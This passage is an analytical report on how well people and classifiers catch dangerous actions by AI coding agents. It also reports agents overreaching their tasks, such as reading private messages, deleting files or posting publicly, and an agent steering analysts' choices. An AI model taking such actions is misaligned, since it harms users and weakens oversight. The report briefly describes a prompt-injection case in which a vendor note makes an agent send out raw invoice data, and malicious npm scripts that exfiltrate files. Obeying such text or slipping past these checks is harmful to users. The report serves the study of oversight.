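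In Yan's experiment, some participants set rules, while 34 others approved or denied each of 18 actions by hand. Seven of those actions went beyond the task. The 34 participants allowed 94% of the actions the task required and 40% of the overreaching ones, so they clearly distinguished the two. Because overreach was common in the study, they approved only about 73% of requests overall. The table shows the results that the same behaviour, and some invented alternatives, would produce if one request in 1,000 were dangerous.

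| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-block rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | 3% | 3% | 97.0% |
| Catches every danger, but also refuses 3% of harmless requests | 100% | 3% | 96.9% |
| Yan's participants | 60% | 6% | 94.0% |

A 93% approval rate is compatible with catching 60% of overreaching actions or none of them. The third and fourth reviewers have almost the same approval rate as Claude Code's users in August, though one is guessing and the other catches every overreaching action. Yan's participants come out close to the 93% that Anthropic reported in March, but that doesn't mean Claude Code users are as good at catching overreaching actions. The participants answered only 18 prompts, and the overreaching actions they saw included mild ones, such as a phone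 call to the airport that 30 of the 34 approved.

The one-in-1,000 base rate is an assumption, since Anthropic doesn't give the real one for permission prompts. Its February study estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls through its public API were irreversible, and users presumably wanted most of those. At a base rate of one in 1,000, people who refuse 3% of requests turn down 30 per 1,000, at least 29 of them harmless. Most refusals would then have nothing to do with danger, and users may have wanted the job done differently. If so, the fall from 7% to 3% could mean that Claude had got better at proposing what people wanted.

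Trębacz and colleagues present the roughly 99% approval rate of OpenAI's Auto-review as a sign of usability. They tested separately whether it catches dangerous actions, using actions they had designed to be dangerous. Human reviewers need the same kind of test, because a high approval rate doesn't show whether they would catch a dangerous action. Override rates for medical alerts are similarly hard to interpret, since a doctor who overrides an alert may well be right to.

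### Better measures of attention

Measuring reading time would help, mainly by identifying approvals given without reading, such as a twenty-line script approved in half a second. Longer times are less informative. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces. With a conventional prompt, the median decision took 16 seconds, and people still approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With an interface that showed the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the agent's steps, the median rose to 33 seconds and unsafe approvals fell to 24%. Some people using the conventional prompt may have read every word, but it didn't contain the information they needed.

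People approved 92% of harmless requests with the conventional prompt and 86% with the fuller interface, a much smaller difference than for unsafe requests. Nearly all requests in everyday use are harmless, so a company would see roughly these two rates in its logs. It might conclude that the fuller interface was slower and a little more annoying, and never learn that unsafe approvals had more than halved.

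Planted tests can measure the catch rate directly. The paid testers in Anthropic's August experiment had a catch rate of 14%, which is much stronger evidence of habitual approval than the 97% figure.

A decline in attention over time would also point to alert fatigue. Anthropic asserts that users give each approval less attention as they see more of them, but its article includes no measurements of attention. The closest field data concern code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their inline comments fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

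Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation. The pull requests weren't getting smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same months. But they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and all four of the main agents received updates during 2025. If the code improved, reviewers may have been right to approve more of it and comment less. Timing data can also be misleading. The median gap between opening a pull request and reviewing it grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because requests sat longer in a queue. Likewise, a permission prompt may stay open for ten minutes just because the user stepped away. To tell whether approvals rise because of fatigue or because the agent has improved, researchers would have to plant equally dangerous requests early and late in a session.

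The contrast between plans and prompts has a similar weakness. It does show that Claude Code users are willing to say no, which counts against the idea that they accept whatever the agent proposes. But a plan involves many choices about how to do the work, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. Plans also tend to come at the start, in prose, when the user is thinking about the task. A permission prompt usually concerns one step in work already under way, so there is less to disagree with. People who ask for plans may also be more careful than those who don't.

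Someone who read plans and permission prompts equally carefully would probably still reject more plans. The 39% figure also doesn't show that people check plans for danger, since they could be rejecting them over the choice of a database. A fairer comparison would put the same unauthorised step, such as deleting a shared branch, in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, then count how many in each group objected to it.

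## What happened when people and a classifier faced the same dangerous actions?

Two experiments from August 2026 tested people and a model on the same actions, and their results seem to conflict. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the people did. In Yan's, people with a model's help blocked slightly less than people working alone. The results differ mostly because the studies differed in who made the final decision and what counted as dangerous.

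### The paired results

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

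The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the tester alone blocked 6. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

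If every session counts as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval is 11.6% to 15.8% for the testers and 86.9% to 90.7% for the classifier. The classifier's rate is 75.4 percentage points higher, with an interval of 72.7 to 78.1.

The usual significance test for paired results like these is McNemar's. It ignores the 247 commands on which tester and classifier agreed, and asks whether the 806 disagreements could plausibly have come from an even split:

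(800 − 6)² ÷ (800 + 6) ≈ 782

Any value above 3.84 would rule out an even split at the conventional 5% level, so chance is not a serious explanation here.

The interval around the classifier's 89% may be too narrow, though, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. Suppose there were 20, each shown to about 53 testers, and the classifier judged a given command the same way every time. It would then have made 20 independent decisions, not 1,053, and getting 18 of them right would give an interval of roughly 70% to 97%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the testers' rate.

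### Fatigue explains little of the gap

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, considers this pattern more informative than the headline result. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) attributes the testers' decline to the limits of sustained attention, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied around 1950 in people watching for rare signals.

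The testers' block rate fell steeply within a session, but this explains little of the gap between them and the classifier. If every tester had kept blocking at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped 179 commands instead of 143, still 758 fewer than the classifier. By this estimate, the decline accounts for about 5% of the gap, and the rest was there from the start.

So something other than a long session made most testers approve the command. They may have brought the habit from using agents at work. Some may not have understood what the command did, and others may have understood it but not cared, because the machine wasn't theirs. The published figures can't separate these explanations, which matters because the remedies differ. Showing fewer prompts might help a tired developer, but it wouldn't help someone who can't read a shell command.

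Fatigue may not be the cause of the decline, either. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap or how many testers were in each group. If the swap came after a fixed amount of time, for example, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would mostly have been the fastest clickers, who may have been careless from the start. Choosing at random which prompt to swap for each tester would have solved most of this problem.

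### Would a person and a classifier together do better?

The paired table also makes it possible to work out what different combinations of these testers and this classifier would have stopped.

| Arrangement | Commands stopped | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Both check, and either can block | 943 | 89.6% |
| Classifier flags, tester makes the final decision | 137 | 13.0% |

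Keeping the testers as a second check on everything catches six more dangerous actions, an increase of 0.6 percentage points, but somebody has to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions.

A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first misses, but the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 (13.6%). If the sessions were independent, a shortfall that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. The most likely reason is that the commands the classifier missed looked more ordinary, so the few testers who were reading missed them too. But with a small set of commands, one or two inconspicuous ones could have produced the whole effect.

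The last row assumes that testers would answer a flagged prompt as they answered an ordinary one. That is probably too pessimistic, because they would see far fewer prompts, and the prompt could explain why the classifier flagged the action. Still, a design like Copilot's assisted permissions, which leaves the final decision to a person, can stop only the actions that person refuses.

### The limits of the tester experiment

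Anthropic describes the experiment in two paragraphs, and there appears to be no fuller write-up or outside replication. Several features of the design probably made the testers look worse than developers would at work.

Most importantly, the testers had nothing to lose. A command that deletes a directory is frightening on a laptop that holds a year of work, but much less so on a machine that a research vendor set up and will presumably wipe afterwards. Testers who assumed the study wouldn't let them do real damage were correct. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made some testers more careful, but it could have made others less careful if they thought Anthropic was measuring how quickly they finished the task.

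The testers' skills are unclear. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text, but as "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted in a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic gives no figures on their experience with coding agents or the command line. If many rarely used a terminal, the 13.6% understates what working developers would catch.

People usually have an advantage over a classifier because they know what they meant by a request. The vendor's exercise also removed that advantage. This matters little for a blatantly destructive command, which nobody wants, but it would matter for overeager actions, where Anthropic's classifier has done worst.

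The commands were blatant, which probably favoured the classifier. Both rates would likely fall on subtler actions, but the classifier's had further to fall because the testers' was already only 13.6%. Willison describes an action that might get past either of them. A third-party package comes with instructions to fetch model files before running the tests, but the program that fetches them is malicious and sends the user's data elsewhere. The command looks like an ordinary setup step, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against it.

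The test favoured the testers in at least one way, because every one of them saw the dangerous command in a prompt. In everyday use of manual approval, a broad allow rule would let some such commands run without a prompt, so users would catch none of those.

#### The missing false-block rate

Anthropic reports how often the testers refused the dangerous command but not how often they refused harmless ones. A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have refused the dangerous command just as often. If the testers refused ordinary commands at about the 3% rate of Claude Code users, the danger raised their refusal rate by about 11 percentage points over the whole experiment, but by only 2 points after 50 prompts. By then, the content of the command may have had almost no influence on their answers. This is only a guess about the testers, because the 3% comes from other people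 doing other work.

The 0.4% false-block rate that Vonk repeats for the classifier is Anthropic's March figure for real traffic, not for the sessions in this experiment. It would be surprising if the classifier had reached 89% just by blocking a large share of all actions, but the published results don't rule that out.

At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial. Anthropic also cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful without being a nuisance, but the evidence is weak because false blocks alone could produce the same figure. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier reviews 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block.

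#### A company testing its own product

Anthropic commissioned the study, ran its own classifier on the commands and published the result in the article that announced auto mode as the default. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, which leaves less room for bias in the human results. The choice of commands is a bigger concern, because if they resembled the examples already in the classifier's block rules, the classifier had an advantage it wouldn't have with unfamiliar dangers. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* calls the study double-blind, which would be some reassurance, but Anthropic says only that the testers didn't know what the study was measuring.

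Willison accepts the main finding and agrees that constant requests for approval won't produce safe behaviour, but also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. Willison calls for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, and the same request would be reasonable here.

Most of these limits favour the classifier, so the true gap is probably smaller than 75 points. But even if real stakes tripled the human catch rate to 41%, and harder cases cut the classifier's to 83%, its rate on the real overeager actions in March, the classifier would still be ahead by 42 points. So it probably does catch more than people who approve out of habit, though the size of the gap is uncertain. The experiment provides little evidence about careful reviewers, because nobody asked the testers to review carefully or gave them a reason to.

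### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic's second comparison covers people doing their own work, so it avoids the problem of stakes. Anthropic used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of harm, from overwriting a scratch file (0) through deleting rows from a production database (7) to leaking a company's entire source code (10). The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to separate harm the user had requested from harm the agent caused with less direction.

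Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every severity level it tested. It doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags as well as on how much harm occurs. The difference between them therefore doesn't establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. In the following invented example, the two modes are equally dangerous and the pipeline flags every harmful session.

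| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sessions with serious unintended harm | 63 | 63 |
| Sessions flagged for review | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The example reproduces Anthropic's percentages exactly, with no difference in safety. Something similar could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and contain more actions, giving the pipeline more chances to raise a false alarm. But if the pipeline misses more of the harmful sessions under manual approval, the true benefit of auto mode is larger than it looks. Anthropic doesn't describe what triggers a flag.

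Using a model as the grader could also make auto mode look safer than it is. In auto mode, the classifier has already blocked the actions it classified as unauthorised, so the harmful actions that remain are mostly ones it classified as authorised. If the grader makes similar mistakes about consent, it will score some of those actions as requested and leave them out of the count. It would be less likely to miss harmful actions that a person approved, because those haven't passed through the classifier. Human graders who didn't know which mode a session had used could check for this bias.

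The users also differed. Auto mode was optional in May and June, so those who chose it may have been more experienced, with better backups and clearer standing instructions. They may also have given their agents longer and riskier tasks, which would make auto mode's benefit look smaller. Because broad allow rules still apply under manual approval, some of the harm in the 6.3% may have come from commands that never raised a prompt. That harm counts against manual approval as people actually set it up, but it doesn't measure how well they judge the prompts they see.

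In the tester experiment, people let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier 11%, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. In the flagged sessions, the ratio is about 2.6 to 1. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, since one concerns single commands and the other whole sessions. Still, one would expect a smaller gap if people are more careful with their own projects, or if the classifier has more trouble with real cases than with blatant ones. Like the experiment, the flagged sessions favor the classifier, but they are weak evidence about how much harm the switch prevents.

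### When a model flags and a person decides

In Yan's study, the model had a different role, handling some actions automatically and sending the rest to a person. Yan paid Americans from outside the software industry $10 each to supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands, which took about 11 minutes. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the day's tasks. After exclusions that Yan had registered in advance, 113 people remained. One group worked with this model, another approved every action by hand, and a third wrote standing rules.

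| Design | People | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model allows or escalates, person decides the rest | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person's standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The model was Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic was also using for auto mode's classifier by September, though with different instructions. It judged each action once, before the study began, and could only allow the action or escalate it to the person. It allowed 8 actions, all of them necessary, and escalated 10, including all 7 that went beyond the tasks.

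The model escalated all seven overreaching actions, but also 3 of the 11 necessary ones. (With only seven decisions, a perfect score is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 65%.) The failures all came when people reviewed what the model had escalated. The 44 people in this group received 308 prompts about overreaching actions and approved 142 of them, or 46%. If the system had blocked everything the model escalated, it would have stopped every overreaching action. It would also have stopped the 3 necessary ones, so the agent would have completed 73% of its required actions instead of the 97% it completed with people deciding.

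This explains much of the difference between Yan's result and Anthropic's. The two models did about equally well at flagging or blocking dangerous actions, at 100% and 89%. But the classifier's verdict stops the action in Anthropic's auto mode, whereas in Yan's design it only produces a prompt, and the action goes ahead if the person approves it. Under Yan's design, Anthropic's testers and classifier would have stopped only about 13% of the commands if the testers had treated flagged prompts like any others.

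#### Debatable actions

The actions were also very different. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, whereas Yan counted any action that the assigned tasks didn't require as overreach, including some that a reasonable person might welcome.

| Overreaching action | Approved when the person decided on everything | Approved after the model escalated it |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
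| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |

Someone who lets the agent spend $12 on insurance may want the insurance. Yan recognises this and treats what the task authorised and what the person prefers as separate standards. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle various actions, and about three-quarters of the later outcomes matched those answers. Some approvals of overreach are therefore not mistakes, so the 53.9% doesn't measure the same thing as Anthropic's 89% catch rate. Excluding the airport call, people blocked 68% of overreach when they decided on every action and 60% when the model escalated it.

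The debatable actions make it more striking that Yan's participants blocked about 60% when Anthropic's testers blocked 14%. Yan's participants came from outside the software industry and are unlikely to be better judges of risk than professional testers, but they had an easier job. Their prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, while Anthropic's testers saw a command. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so there was always something to find, and the session ended after 18 prompts at most. Participants had also just answered eight questions about spending, sending, deleting and private data, which probably made them more alert. Any of these differences could have raised their block rate, and comparing the two studies can't show which mattered most.

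#### Fewer prompts didn't bring more refusals

One argument for letting a model filter the prompts is that people will look harder at the ones that remain. In Yan's study, people who saw only escalated actions did take longer, about 12 seconds per prompt compared with about 8 for those who saw everything (average time divided by number of prompts). Much of the extra time could be because the escalated prompts were harder. Even with the extra time, they blocked 5.7 percentage points less overreach. Yan didn't test the difference in blocking directly, and the margins of error on the study's other comparisons are 11 or 12 points either way, so it could easily be chance.

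Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire people, in which case the filter had little fatigue to relieve. The prompts also described each action neutrally, without recommending an answer. People who knew that a model had checked the routine actions, but not why this one had been sent to them, had little reason to be suspicious. A prompt that explained the model's objection might have produced more refusals, as the fuller interface did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but Yan didn't try one.

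The standing rules did worst, blocking 20 points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% interval, 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-assisted group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, a person approved 133 when the agent asked and a rule allowed the other 15, so automatic permission was not the main cause.

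Assignment was only partly random. Yan first assigned people to all three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it was smaller. Without the later recruits, that group shrinks from 35 people to 16, and the rules look slightly worse, blocking 25 points less than approval of every action. The other two groups contain only people assigned at random, so the later recruitment doesn't affect the comparison between deciding on every action and deciding only on those a model escalates.

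Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, and their ratings didn't differ reliably. Yet people using standing rules let through about 60% of the overreach, compared with about 40% for people asked to approve each action. Surveying users about how much control they felt would not have alerted a company that one design protected them less.

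## How much does careful human review catch?

Anthropic's paid testers, who weren't asked to look for danger, stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Players of a browser game in the summer of 2026 focused almost entirely on spotting dangerous commands. They approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Some commands were routine, such as `npm test`, while others would have exposed the user's passwords.

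scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, by the game's developer, covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them.

| Type of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Delete everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Add a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
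| Sending data out or running outside code | Install a package with a misspelt name | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task's scope | Print the user's cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands. Anthropic's commands were blatant too, so difficulty recognising them probably doesn't explain why its testers caught so few. The players had been warned and had a reason to look. Many presumably came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so they may also have known the command line better than the testers.

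The average includes people who weren't really reviewing. About 7% of players approved every prompt, and without them the average catch rate would be about 71%. Others blocked everything, which raises the average. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Even those players were not necessarily near-perfect reviewers, because each run had three or four threats among about ten commands, and a player with an ordinary catch rate of 66% would catch them all about a quarter of the time.

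Players also blocked many harmless commands. They stopped the agent from clearing out a build folder 45% of the time, from ending a process that was occupying a network port 43% of the time, and from switching to the company's internal package server 59% of the time. A developer who did this at work would soon have an agent that got little done, or would give up and approve more.

Some of the "errors" are debatable. For example, 45.9% of players approved a command that prints `~/.zshrc`, a shell settings file. Some developers keep passwords in that file and others don't, so the right answer depends on whose machine it is. A real user would know whether theirs contains any, which is one reason the game may understate what careful users catch. The time pressure and unfamiliar project also made the game harder than reading prompts about one's own work. On the other hand, the players had volunteered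 for a game about spotting threats, and few working developers are looking for threats when they read their prompts.

### Developers who know there is a flaw

Security researchers have run similar experiments on code review, where the reviewer has more time and more to read. The best-known results predate today's coding agents. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven.

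In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz and colleagues gave 146 people a code change that failed to check its input properly. They first asked for an ordinary review, then told those who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability. Many found it on the second look, but 60 still didn't, so 59% had found it by the end. In a follow-up, *Less is More* (2022), the same group found that asking reviewers to focus on security greatly improved detection, while adding a security checklist did not clearly improve it further.

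Being told to look therefore helps a lot, but even people who know that something is wrong often can't find it. A shell command is much shorter than a code change, so these percentages don't apply directly to permission prompts. They apply most closely when approving a command means approving a script the user would have to open and read.

### Dangers that the prompt doesn't show

The command players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. `npm run` executes whatever the project's `package.json` file lists under the given name. In the game, the listed script sent its results to an outside server, although the command looks like a request to measure a program's size.

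The script's text was visible in the agent's history, just above the prompt, so a player who read everything could have caught the attack. Most players apparently read only the command. Across three threats of this kind, players missed 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that send data out or run outside code.

At work, the malicious code might not be on the screen. A Hacker News commenter pointed out to the game's developer that it could be in a file that the script calls, or in a third-party package that this file imports. Reading the command `npm run build` would not reveal it. The user would have to inspect every file the agent had changed since the last safe run, which few people would do for a routine build.

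Sometimes no single step is dangerous. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nobody could tell from the permission prompt alone that sending the file breaks the original instruction.

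In their November 2026 experiment, with 20 volunteers per interface, people caught more as the prompt supplied more of the missing information.

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False-block rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
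| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last interface shows a quote of the user's restriction and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, with links to the supporting events. The user then decides whether the action breaks the rule.

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Arranging them better reduced unsafe approvals by about another 8 percentage points, but after statistical adjustment the 95% interval ran from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so the arrangement may have made no difference. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 whether they saw the log or the rearranged version.

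The volunteers also had an advantage over users of a real product, because the statements of consequences they saw were always correct. A real monitor has to work out the consequences by tracking where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If people refused 76% of the violations it explained to them, the two together would stop about 68%, plus any that people caught without its help. Letting the monitor block actions directly would stop more. When the researchers did that with one agent, the number of malicious runs with unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6, out of 120, while the number of harmless runs completed fell from 104 to 100.

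An interface could also accurately describe the action a user approves, but a different action could then run. Hossain and colleagues cite research on this problem, called "approval laundering". Closer reading can't prevent it, so the software has to tie the approval to the exact action and ask again if anything changes.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

A third of the commands in the game were threats, and half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe. In ordinary work, the share is probably far below 1%. This difference matters because people miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

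Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the low-prevalence effect in 2005. When they reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the effect in many other tasks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% of searches or fewer contain one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

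Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe the usual explanation. People's ability to distinguish targets from harmless items changes little. Instead, they demand more evidence before they report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms and miss more. Signal detection theory measures the first of these, the ability to distinguish, as d′:

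d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-block rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With the best interface in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, z(75.8%) is 0.70 and z(14.2%) is −1.07, so d′ is 1.77. With the plainest prompt, d′ is 1.26, so the fuller interface helped people distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones and didn't just make them refuse more.

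Suppose these reviewers moved to ordinary work, where danger is rare, and became as reluctant to refuse as Claude Code users, who turned down about 3% of prompts in August. If d′ stayed at 1.77, z(catch rate) would be 1.77 − 1.88 = −0.11, so they would catch 46% of dangerous actions. The catch rate for participants in Yan's experiment who reviewed every action by hand would fall from 60% to about 47%. To match the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic reported for its classifier in March, either group would have to let through about 80% of dangerous actions.

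These figures are estimates of how far a catch rate could fall without any loss of skill. The calculation pools people who differ in ability, assumes bell-shaped distributions and takes the 3% from another group. It could also be too optimistic. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. Someone whose mind has wandered isn't weighing the evidence, so their d′ would fall too.

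#### Would the effect appear with permission prompts?

There is good reason for doubt, because in several studies that Caruso and colleagues review, the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without feedback, drivers looking for road hazards and people examining blood cells didn't become more reluctant to report rare targets. In some categorization tasks, people even started to count more items as targets when real ones became scarce.

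Permission prompts give no explicit feedback, but users do see what happens after they approve a command. After a thousand approvals in which the tests pass and nothing breaks, a user has good grounds to expect the next command to be safe too. If one of those thousand commands leaked a password, the user would probably see nothing unusual and count it as another success. Approving commands therefore seems closer to the experiments with feedback than to those without it, though nobody appears to have tested this with agent commands, and reading one line of text is a different task from searching a crowded picture.

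The game was almost the opposite of this. It froze for a couple of seconds after an error, so players quickly learned that threats were common and that mistakes slowed them down. Both lessons would tend to keep them suspicious.

Planting test cases among real actions might make human reviewers more suspicious. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Scattering 50 extra displays with known targets among 250 real ones improved detection of the real targets without raising false alarms. A further experiment suggested that this worked by making targets seem more common.

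However, the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. A company that plants only blatant deletions may train its reviewers to spot what they already catch, while they still approve `npm run analyze`. The study also added many targets, raising the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If one in 1,000 prompts is dangerous, reaching 25% would take about 330 planted dangers per 1,000 real prompts. No developer would put up with that many, though a smaller number might also help.

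### When the agent recommends the action

People have usually just read the agent's explanation of why a step is needed when they answer a permission prompt. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. The bias includes both following a bad recommendation and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

An Anthropic trial published in October 2026 tested how strongly an agent can steer experts. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to use Claude Code to estimate whether an advice programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then to recommend expanding or ending the programme.

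The work involved four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice, and hidden instructions told it to argue for that option honestly. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the instructions also forbade it to falsify data and told it to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

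The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. When explaining their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, about 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But the randomly assigned preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent may therefore have shaped the outcome mainly through the earlier choices.

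The 86% is not the rate at which experts approve dangerous actions. Both options were defensible, so analysts who followed the agent made no error, and the trial can't be used to calculate a miss rate. It also didn't test whether people would accept a clearly harmful step. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis, and the agent was instructed to take a side.

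Deferring may have been sensible. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. The agent may not have caused the difference, because people who work without one may differ in other ways. Still, people have a reason to trust an agent that is usually right, just as they have a reason to approve prompts that are usually harmless.

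The trial is most relevant to overeager actions, where the danger often comes from misjudging what the user wanted. For example, a confident explanation from the agent could persuade a reviewer that "clean up old branches" includes branches on the shared server. In 77% of the trial's decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and a permission prompt also appears after the agent has chosen an action. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, a human reviewer sees the agent's explanation, and a careful reviewer may be more influenced by it because they read all of it.

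The same problem could affect prompts that state consequences. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the bias it is meant to counter, and they propose testing whether reviewers catch deliberately false summaries. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI systems also erodes the skills that oversight depends on.

### What range is defensible?

A reasonable estimate is that a developer who expects trouble, reads each request and can see what the action would do catches between about 60% and 90% of unsafe actions. The upper end fits blatantly destructive actions, since the game's players caught 88% of them. The lower end fits actions whose danger depends on privacy, consent or earlier steps. The rate falls below this range when the prompt hides the action's effect. Players caught only 35% of the `npm run analyze` requests, and volunteers with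 the plainest prompt caught 45% of unsafe requests.

That range comes from tests in which threats were common, and there is no measured figure for rare threats. The true rate for those is probably lower, perhaps below half, as in the signal detection example. Careful reviewers in these experiments also blocked 6% to 14% of harmless actions. At those rates, they would refuse 6,000 to 14,000 harmless actions over 100,000 mostly harmless prompts.

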